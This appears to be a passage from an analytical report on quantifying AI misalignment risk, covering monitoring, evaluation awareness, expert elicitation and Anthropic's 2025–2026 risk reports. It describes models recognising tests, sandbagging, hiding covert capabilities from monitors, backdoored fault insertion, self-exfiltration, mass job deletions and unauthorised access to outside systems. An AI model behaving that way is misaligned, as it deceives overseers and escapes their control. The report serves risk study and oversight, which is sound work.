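Anthropic therefore relies mainly on monitoring how its own staff use the new model. Staff give it real tasks and real tools, and the monitoring revealed the reckless workarounds that the company reported. But staff use is less varied than public use, and staff are less likely to put the model in strange or hostile situations.

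Counting rare events in real use also requires a very accurate grader. The monitor that caught 72% of synthetic examples flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. If a harmful action occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a million outputs would contain about ten. At those rates, the monitor would catch about seven of them and raise around 12,000 flags. The count would then depend on how well people and other software could find those seven among the flags.

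The count also depends on what reviewers are looking for. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the review process did not bring them to a researcher, probably because a later stage focused on the company's main risk pathways. The company in the coding example would want to count such deletions.

Even a perfect count of how often a model has done something can mislead if conditions change. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put faults into code only under certain conditions, which didn't arise in the company's normal internal use. Its pre-release audit missed the problem, although its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour and its audits had detected the misaligned models in all the earlier exercises. Anthropic points out that such a model would cause no harm in this way until its use changed,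 for example because staff gave it a new tool. A clean record from before the change would be little evidence of the risk after it.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in use. If the model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, the measured rate of unwanted behaviour will be too low, even if the test is realistic in every way its designers considered.

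If a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. If it doesn't fail in any of the 1,000 either, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 tests would give. If it recognises every test, a clean result provides no bound. The 1,000 unrecognised tests in the first case may also be unrepresentative, since they could be the simplest ones.

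Researchers learn more by measuring how a model's behaviour changes when they reduce its awareness of being tested than by measuring only how often it recognises a test. The recognition rate is not enough to correct the results, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test and repeated its behavioural tests. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, in particular compliance with harmful instructions and with attempts at misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

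Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk that evaluation awareness undermines its overall assessment. Its main argument is that monitored internal use is "inherently immune" to the problem because the tasks are real. It treats the suppression experiment as further support, mainly for extreme situations that internal use doesn't cover. It has also made some tests more realistic by giving the model working computers and copies of Anthropic's real code, but hasn't measured how much this helps and largely doesn't rely on it.

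The argument from internal use is convincing for everyday behaviour, where there are many real cases to observe. The suppression experiment is weaker evidence. Anthropic has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real to the model, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests. If behaviour changes only slightly, awareness may matter little, or the model may still have been partly aware. An increase in misaligned behaviour is also ambiguous, because altering a model's internal activity can affect its behaviour in other ways.

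The Alignment Research Center suggests that low-probability estimation could eventually help detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model should occasionally misjudge a situation, so its estimated chance of catastrophic behaviour would be higher than a harmless model's. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise to distinguish the two. Nobody has shown that this works on a large model, so for now the evidence about how models behave in extreme situations comes mostly from tests that a model might recognise.

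Internal use can't easily fill that gap, because serious opportunities for harm are rare in ordinary work. If one session in 10,000 presents such an opportunity, a million clean sessions contain only about 100. By the rule of three, the model could still act on as many as 3% of those opportunities.

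## Using expert judgement and allowing for a flawed analysis

Testing and forecasting don't give a usable number for every branch of a probability tree. The company in the coding example can test its backups, but it can't measure by experiment how much damage a deletion would do to customers it doesn't have yet. For branches like this, assessors ask experts for estimates, a procedure called elicitation.

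### Asking the experts

Most forms of elicitation descend from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, write down their estimates privately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Because the first estimates are private, the most senior person can't set everyone else's answer.

SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". As Murray and colleagues describe it in their account of SaferAI's method, it has four steps:

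1. Each expert studies the evidence and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two.
2. The group discusses the estimates, and experienced forecasters question the reasons behind them.
3. Each expert revises the estimates alone.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. They choose their own level of confidence because people tend to be overconfident when an organiser demands a fixed one, such as a 90% range.

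Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its largest study, and nine accepted. Knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities, so the organisers provide practice exercises. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to AI risk modelling. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they rate at 10% happen, and nobody can check this for catastrophes that have never occurred.

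Organisers can at least check whether an expert is paying attention. SaferAI once took twelve probabilities, falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three, and sent all twelve to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of historical data.

### From a test score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated its chance of success at 25% without a language model. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the experts estimated how likely the group would be to succeed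 if that were the hardest task its language model could solve. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

Eleven of the twenty people invited agreed to take part. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts thought the language models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put the chance at between 40% and 65%.

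Most of that second range came from a split between the two groups of experts. For the hardest task, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and both were 38% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The second thought that hacking exercises are much tidier than real malware development. Both groups had the same materials, but each settled on its own explanation during discussion. Close agreement within a group is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who haven't discussed the question with each other.

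The average of the five estimates is 58%, which none of the experts believed. A risk record containing only this average would leave out the most useful result, that the answer depends on how well the exercises represent real attacks. Researchers could investigate that directly by measuring how much a model helps people with realistic work.

SaferAI then ran a larger study, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine experts gave 50 estimates each for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did,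 but for one expert the correlation between the two was only 0.08. Another expert apparently didn't take into account the starting figure for an attack without AI, and gave a value three times lower. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Estimates of an emergent tendency will probably vary even more, because experts have no equivalent of the 25% starting point.

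### Language models as estimators

A traditional three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026). In *Scalable Delphi*, they tested whether language models could replace the experts. They had one model answer in each of five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer.

In one test, the panel estimated an AI agent's hidden score on a hacking benchmark from other agents' scores. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other agents' scores. But the true score fell within the panellists' stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model.

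Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's malware study. The two groups of human experts differed by almost 17 points, and GPT-5.1's estimates were within five points, on average, of those from the group that gave higher numbers. A model can therefore match one group of experts closely and still be wrong. In SaferAI's own comparison, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study, so the two teams are not fully independent.

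Simulated panels also agree too easily. Lorenz and Fritz found that first estimates differed by 2.4 points when they changed only the role and by 4.8 points when they changed only the model. After the panellists had seen a summary of each other's views, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and an assessor would learn more by using several models.

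The main advantage of a simulated panel is that it is easy to question again. One question was only about the size of a ransom payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and got estimates from GPT-5.1 that were close to the human ones. A company could use such a panel to find badly worded questions before putting them to human experts. It shouldn't rely on a model to estimate the chance that the same model, or a closely related one, has a hidden tendency.

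### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new agent will disable its own monitoring within a year. Their answers are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%.

Another rule uses the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/9. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives:

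(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

This is a probability of about 1.0%. If the company's limit were 2%, the choice of rule would determine whether it released the agent.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and the company has no idea which. This reasonably describes experts who hold different theories, like the two groups in the malware study. The mean also preserves a lone warning, since the expert who said 10% accounts for nine-tenths of the result. But one careless high answer can decide the outcome.

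The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts understand the problem in much the same way and their estimates differ mainly through random error. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles each expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to any expert who is overconfident that nothing will happen. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would still be 3.7%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other experts said.

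For a ruinous harm, the arithmetic mean is the safer default, because ignoring a correct warning could be far worse than investigating a false one. The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds matters much less for probabilities near the middle of the scale. For the hardest malware task, the arithmetic mean is 58% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 59%.

Combining experts' estimates separately for each branch can also distort the result for a whole tree. Suppose one expert gives two branches 1% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 50%. The experts' own trees imply risks of 0.1% and 5%, which average 2.55%. Averaging each branch first gives 5.5% and 30%, which multiply to 1.65%. SaferAI avoids this in its simulations by picking one expert at a time and using that person's estimates throughout the tree.

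### Words and numbers

Many risk assessments give the result in words, which readers interpret very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Official definitions differ as well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. On European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. When Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell from the words alone whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

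Publishing definitions of probability terms helps only a little. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers' interpretations improved when the numerical range appeared next to the words. This misreading matters most for rare catastrophes, where a reader may take "very unlikely" to mean a risk hundreds of times higher than the assessor meant.

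Numbers can also go into a calculation, and other people can check them later. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold increase that never appears gives a clear reason to review the model.

Replacing numbers with words leaves the uncertainty in place and makes it harder to see. Numbers do have drawbacks, because they can look more certain than they are. A figure of 0.03% could come from thousands of tests or from one person's guess, and people may quote it without its assumptions. Some experts will also refuse to give a number they can't defend. These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary precision, so the company in the coding example could write "very unlikely: 0.003% to 0.3% in the first year, based mainly on judgement".

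### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even that range assumes that the tree is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

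Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The original tree in the coding example gave a 0.03% chance of irreversible data loss. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of the loss if so, the total is:

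0.0003 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000785, or about 0.08%

Nearly two-thirds of this total comes from the possible flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower the total to 0.054%, while halving the 0.03% would lower it to 0.064%, so the company would gain more by checking its analysis than by improving the safeguards the analysis covers.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In the coding example, the theory might include the assumption that an AI's written reasoning reflects how it makes decisions. The model is the tree, which could lack a branch or a dependency, and the calculations could contain an arithmetic mistake. If the company is 99% confident in the theory, 97% confident in the tree given the theory, and 99% confident in the arithmetic, the chance that all three are right is about 95%. The shared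 weakness in the company's tests and monitor was a flaw in the tree. Accounting for it raised the estimate to 0.12%, even though the theory and arithmetic contained no errors.

Such flaws occur even when experts know that a mistake would be dangerous. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

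Retractions give a rough idea of how common errors are in published research. One analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, used about 30 steps to put the risk of producing dangerous matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the accelerator had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw in the safety case. The analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe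 its destruction. The corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger was greater than estimated.

Some claimed probabilities are far too low for any such argument to support, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly higher. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on particle physics and catastrophic risk.

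### The Space Shuttle estimates

The official estimate of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle was far too low. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from engineers and the lowest from NASA's managers. Feynman observed that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

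He also explained how a flawed argument had made the danger look smaller. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers had treated each safe return as proof that the erosion was acceptable. In one case the gas burned a third of the way through a seal, which managers described as a safety factor of three. But the engineers had designed the seals not to erode at all, so the damage was evidence that they didn't understand what was happening.

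If the managers had allowed even a 1% chance that their analysis was wrong and the engineers' figure of one in 100 was right, the formula would have given a total risk of about one in 9,000, eleven times their official figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers', so someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' after the accident.

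NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Two losses are too few to measure the rate precisely, but the engineers' estimate was clearly much closer. The highest estimate isn't always the best, but the engineers had direct knowledge of the parts, and a developer's own safety researchers may have a similar advantage over the executives who approve a release.

### Is the correction just guesswork?

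The 5% and the 1% in the coding example are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them:

| Chance of a serious flaw | 0.1% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 0.22% | 2.0% |

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these numbers. But a company that leaves out the correction is also guessing, because it treats the risk from a flaw as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the *Challenger* disaster to answer a broader objection, that probabilities of AI disaster have no objective basis. The Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, and someone who has to make a decision can't avoid using rough estimates from experts.

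A company can also work backwards from its limit, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. In the coding example, the limit is 0.1%. If the chance of a flaw in the analysis is 5%, the agent is acceptable only if the risk given a flaw is below about 1.4%. Staff may not be able to say whether that risk is 0.5% or 1%, but they can discuss whether they have good reason to think it is below 1.4%. If they have no good reason, the case for release is incomplete.

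Critics can also object that a flaw might mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This is convincing for one in a billion but less so for 0.03%, where the company could easily have overestimated the tendency or underestimated its backups. The 1% should therefore be an average over all the ways the analysis could be wrong, including those that would mean the agent is safer than estimated. If the company considers only mistakes that understate the risk, its correction will be too large.

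Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The coding agent is different because the company can describe how the agent would cause the harm, and holding it back would clearly prevent that harm.

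A second argument can shrink the correction. If another team reaches the same 0.03% by a separate argument, also with a 5% chance of a flaw, and the two teams' errors are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 0.25%. The total then falls from 0.08% to about 0.032%. For their errors to be independent, the second team would have to use different evidence, such as a trial in which the agent tries to delete dummy data without any monitor reading its reasoning. If it relied on the same monitoring results as the first team, one mistake could invalidate both arguments, and the chance that both are flawed would still be close to 5%.

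## Combining the estimates into one rating: Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic states its overall rating as a phrase, whereas the company in the coding example ended with a percentage that it could compare with a limit. The phrases in Anthropic's successive assessments of misalignment look similar, but the reasoning behind them changed a good deal between October 2025 and August 2026.

| Assessment | Main models | Rating |
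|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

These ratings concern indirect harm. In its February report, Anthropic prioritised sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by at least half. If that likelihood were otherwise 4%, such sabotage would raise it to at least 6%.

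### From four claims to two probabilities

Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on. They assessed what Claude Opus 4 could do, how it tended to behave and which safeguards limited it, then combined these into one overall conclusion. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August, so it was two months old when Anthropic (2025) published the result.

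In February 2026, Anthropic organised the argument into four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and what training rewards, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests before release found no dangerous goals that the model pursued consistently.
- The model could not have undermined those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason out of sight or to complete long tasks.

The claims support each other. A clean test result is weak evidence if the model can fake it, and a model with bad goals is less dangerous if it can't carry out a long plan. But an assessor couldn't multiply the claims together, so a reader who doubted one couldn't work out how much the rating should change.

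The April update on Mythos Preview came closer to a probability tree. For each pathway, Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt the harmful action, and then whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Evidence about the first factor came from tests, training records, earlier models and use by Anthropic's own staff. Evidence about the second came mainly from the design, coverage and measured performance of the safeguards. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly were used as evidence about both. The two factors therefore share a cause, as the pre-release tests and the monitor did in the coding example.

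Splitting the risk this way helps to explain why Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk higher than that of earlier models, even though it called the model its best-aligned so far. Mythos Preview was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, and so at getting around restrictions, and staff gave it more autonomy. If the chance of an attempt falls by a third while the chance of success doubles, the risk still rises by a third.

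Anthropic also gave less weight to its earlier argument that a new model would probably resemble its predecessors, none of which had shown dangerous goals in use. The gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. Anthropic's attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk at the time, but it said that the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models.

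In February, Anthropic considered serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, as senior technical staff do. In April, it wrote only that the impact of concern would be "higher" in that case. The change removed a useful benchmark just as the company was reporting that its newest model worked more autonomously than any before it, though it may have been a minor edit.

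### The August formula

The August assessment covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out the structure. Anthropic starts with the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behaviour in these models, after allowing for safeguards, and divides it by source:

total risk = risk through the eight named pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

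Misalignment is engineered if a person or another AI model plants it on purpose. Anthropic rates this risk low because a capable hidden fault would be difficult to insert without detection, and few people would have a motive. It also rates the risk through other pathways low, for the reasons already discussed. Most of the analysis concerns misalignment that arises naturally and leads to harm through the named pathways. Anthropic divides this into three kinds:

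- Known misalignment consists of faults that the company has already seen.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment is an undiscovered fault that affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is an undiscovered fault that only particular situations bring out.

For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

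| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, jointly with harm | Low, jointly with probability | Low |

**Known misalignment.** Anthropic considers the probability high because it has observed examples. It considers the expected harm low because the models seem to misbehave only in trying to do their assigned task well, and it has seen no sign of covert misalignment. Deliberate underperformance might not have shown up in this evidence, and when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

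The last factor depends on four steps. A model that takes harmful actions will probably do so many times, many of those attempts will happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors will catch at least one, and staff will then prevent most of the harm. Suppose 60% of attempts are monitored and the monitors catch half of those. A single attempt then has a 30% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one rises to 99.9% if the model makes 20 independent attempts.

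The argument is therefore much stronger for harm that builds up slowly than for a single irreversible act. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm from internal use, which it expects to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment. It also has a separate argument about diffuse sandbagging, which it thinks is unlikely to be catastrophic and possible to catch. It expects outside customers to use its models less and more conservatively, but describes the harm there as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

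In its August report, Anthropic rates **unknown pervasive misalignment** "very unlikely", but none of its four arguments supports that rating by itself. Anthropic considers the problem "unlikely" based on each of two arguments, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It considers the problem only "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experiments with deliberately harmful training or its review of how it trained the current models.

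Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone initially gives pervasive misalignment a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, and each argument cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. After four independent arguments, the chance is about 0.3%. If the arguments overlap so much that they amount to only two, it is about 2.7%. Anthropic's arguments do overlap, because those based on earlier models and those based on current tests both depend on the assumption that the company would have noticed a serious problem.

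The argument from experiments is probably the weakest of the four. Anthropic has trained models to misbehave pervasively, but the resulting behaviour wasn't subtle, and the company doesn't expect such pervasive misalignment without deliberate training. It said it became less confident in this argument after the Hugging Face hack. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also finds the argument weak, but accepts the conclusion based on all four arguments together.

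Anthropic gives no rating for the harm that pervasive misalignment would cause. It thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm, so its combined rating depends mostly on one of the three factors, how likely the misalignment is to exist.

**Unknown context-dependent misalignment.** The arguments here are similar to those for pervasive misalignment, but weaker, because a fault that appears rarely is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument is reasonable for a model whose abilities are well understood, but it doesn't rule out the risk from a model that has hidden what it can do.

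### What depends on covert capabilities

The most important claim in Anthropic's assessment, which isn't part of the formula, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If a model can't do this, a lack of warning signs is good evidence that it isn't seriously misaligned, but a misaligned model that could do it would also show no warning signs.

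An example with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 possible models have pervasive misalignment, and 10% of those also have strong covert capabilities. A misaligned model shows no warning signs 95% of the time if it has these capabilities and 5% of the time if it doesn't. For simplicity, suppose harmless models never show warning signs.

| Group | Number of models | Number with no warning signs |
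|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Misaligned, without covert capabilities | 4,500 | 225 |
| Misaligned, with covert capabilities | 500 | 475 |

If a developer's model shows no warning signs, the chance that it is misaligned is 700 out of 95,700, or about 0.7%. This is well below the original 5% and could fairly be called very low. But more than two-thirds of the misaligned models that show no warning signs have covert capabilities.

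That also affects how well the safeguards work. Suppose they fail to prevent 20% of the harm from an ordinary misaligned model and 90% from one with covert capabilities. An assessor who averaged over all misaligned models, 10% of which have these capabilities, would estimate that the safeguards fail to prevent 27% of the harm. Among the 700 models that passed the tests, the average is about 68%. Although both numbers seem reasonable, multiplying 0.7% by 27% would therefore understate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

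If every misaligned model had covert capabilities, the chance of misalignment after a clean record would be 4.8%, compared with 0.26% if none did. Combined with the safeguards' higher failure rate, this would make the risk about eighty times as high. Anthropic's overall rating is therefore only as reliable as its evidence about covert capabilities. It calls them "unlikely", a weaker term than the "very unlikely" it uses for pervasive misalignment.

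Some of the evidence would still hold. Staff can inspect training tasks for bad incentives without trusting the model's behaviour, and restrictions on what a model can access don't depend on reading its reasoning. The argument that models can't yet carry out long, complex operations would also hold, unless the model had underperformed on the tests of those abilities.

That possibility is hard to rule out. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that, according to Anthropic, a model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or because it has a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. A test of covert capabilities has to ask for deception, so an honest model that refuses to deceive and a deceptive one that hides its skill could get the same low score.

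### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the most relevant ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The company thought its evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the higher rating was a cautious choice in a borderline case.

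The incidents mattered more for what they implied about the other estimates than for the harm they did. Now that models have attacked real companies, the claim that naturally occurring misalignment would be mild and easy to notice is less convincing. That claim also helps justify the low probability given to undiscovered misalignment, so a small loss of confidence in it can matter more than a new entry under known misalignment.

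According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings for two of the company's four threat models rose, though neither went above "low". One was misalignment, and the other was the risk that people would use a model to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had discovered that some of its safeguards against such use had been off for eleven months.

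The gap was on platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had taken part in 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later searched those conversations and found no clear malicious use. But its February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, and the company concluded that other problems it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for possible flaws in an analysis, though Anthropic made it only after finding one.

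The rating for automated research is less clear. ai.rud.is describes it as staying at "low", but with less conviction because the models had become too capable for the best tests. However, Anthropic's February summary had rated this risk "very low".

Anthropic also warns, among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would weaken several of the arguments at once. Experience with earlier models would be a weaker guide to a new one, and the claim that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe could stop being true between one assessment and the next. Model 2 was only slightly more capable than Mythos 5, so assessing them didn't require a large extrapolation from one to the other, but assessing a successor might.

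The speed of development makes this limitation more serious. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If models now gain as much in six months as they used to gain in a year, a report covering six months will be further out of date before the next one appears, even if progress is gradual. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, so it left out Claude Opus 5, which came out shortly afterwards.

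### Objections to the August assessment

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds that many of Anthropic's claims treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and calls much of the reasoning "hand-wavy". This kind of inference can be valid, as in the invented example above, where a clean record made misalignment much less likely. But it requires an estimate of how often the test would miss the problem, and nobody has that estimate for a model that might be hiding its abilities.

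Some of the terms may also be impossible to measure. Anthropic can count known faults and test how often its monitors catch examples of them, but it can't observe how much harm pervasive misalignment would cause. Leaving that factor unrated is at least candid. It is almost as hard to check how much of a catastrophe safeguards would prevent, because staff can practise responding to small incidents but not to a model that has spent months preparing.

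A third difficulty is that the formula uses words instead of numbers. The risk from known misalignment is high × low × low. If "high" means close to 100% and "low" means 10%, the result is about 1%. If "low" means 1%, the result is about 0.01%. The other terms add more ambiguity. The formula shows which estimates matter, but a reader can't use it to check that the factors produce the overall rating, or to work out how much changing one factor should change the rating.

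Anthropic acknowledges many of the underlying problems. Besides sudden change with scale, it lists three limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

Kumari adds that, according to Anthropic, models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers think. That would weaken confidence in both the safeguards and the tests.

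These limitations largely match the critics' objections, but critics still dispute whether the rating already allows for them. If Anthropic had written, for example, that its central estimate was 0.1% and that the possibility of covert capabilities raised it to 0.3%, critics could argue about the size of that adjustment. Because the result is given only as "low", two people can agree on every limitation and still disagree about whether the rating is right.

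Most of those numbers would be guesses, so Anthropic has some reason to avoid them. Breaking the risk into parts is useful even without numbers, because critics can then object to a particular factor instead of the whole assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* welcomes the attempt to formalise the risks, though it expresses doubts about the arguments. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, was initially sceptical of the reports but called this one a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst of what it knew.

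### What reviewers could check

Outsiders cannot easily test that assumption, so the value of a review depends heavily on the reviewers' access. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of the pilot. METR wrote the external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR could therefore judge whether the public could see the evidence that mattered, although Anthropic had collected that evidence itself.

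For the later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could also draw on its own measurements of the length of task the model could complete, and on preliminary results from its unreleased evaluations. This evidence is useful because an error in Anthropic's tests wouldn't necessarily affect it.

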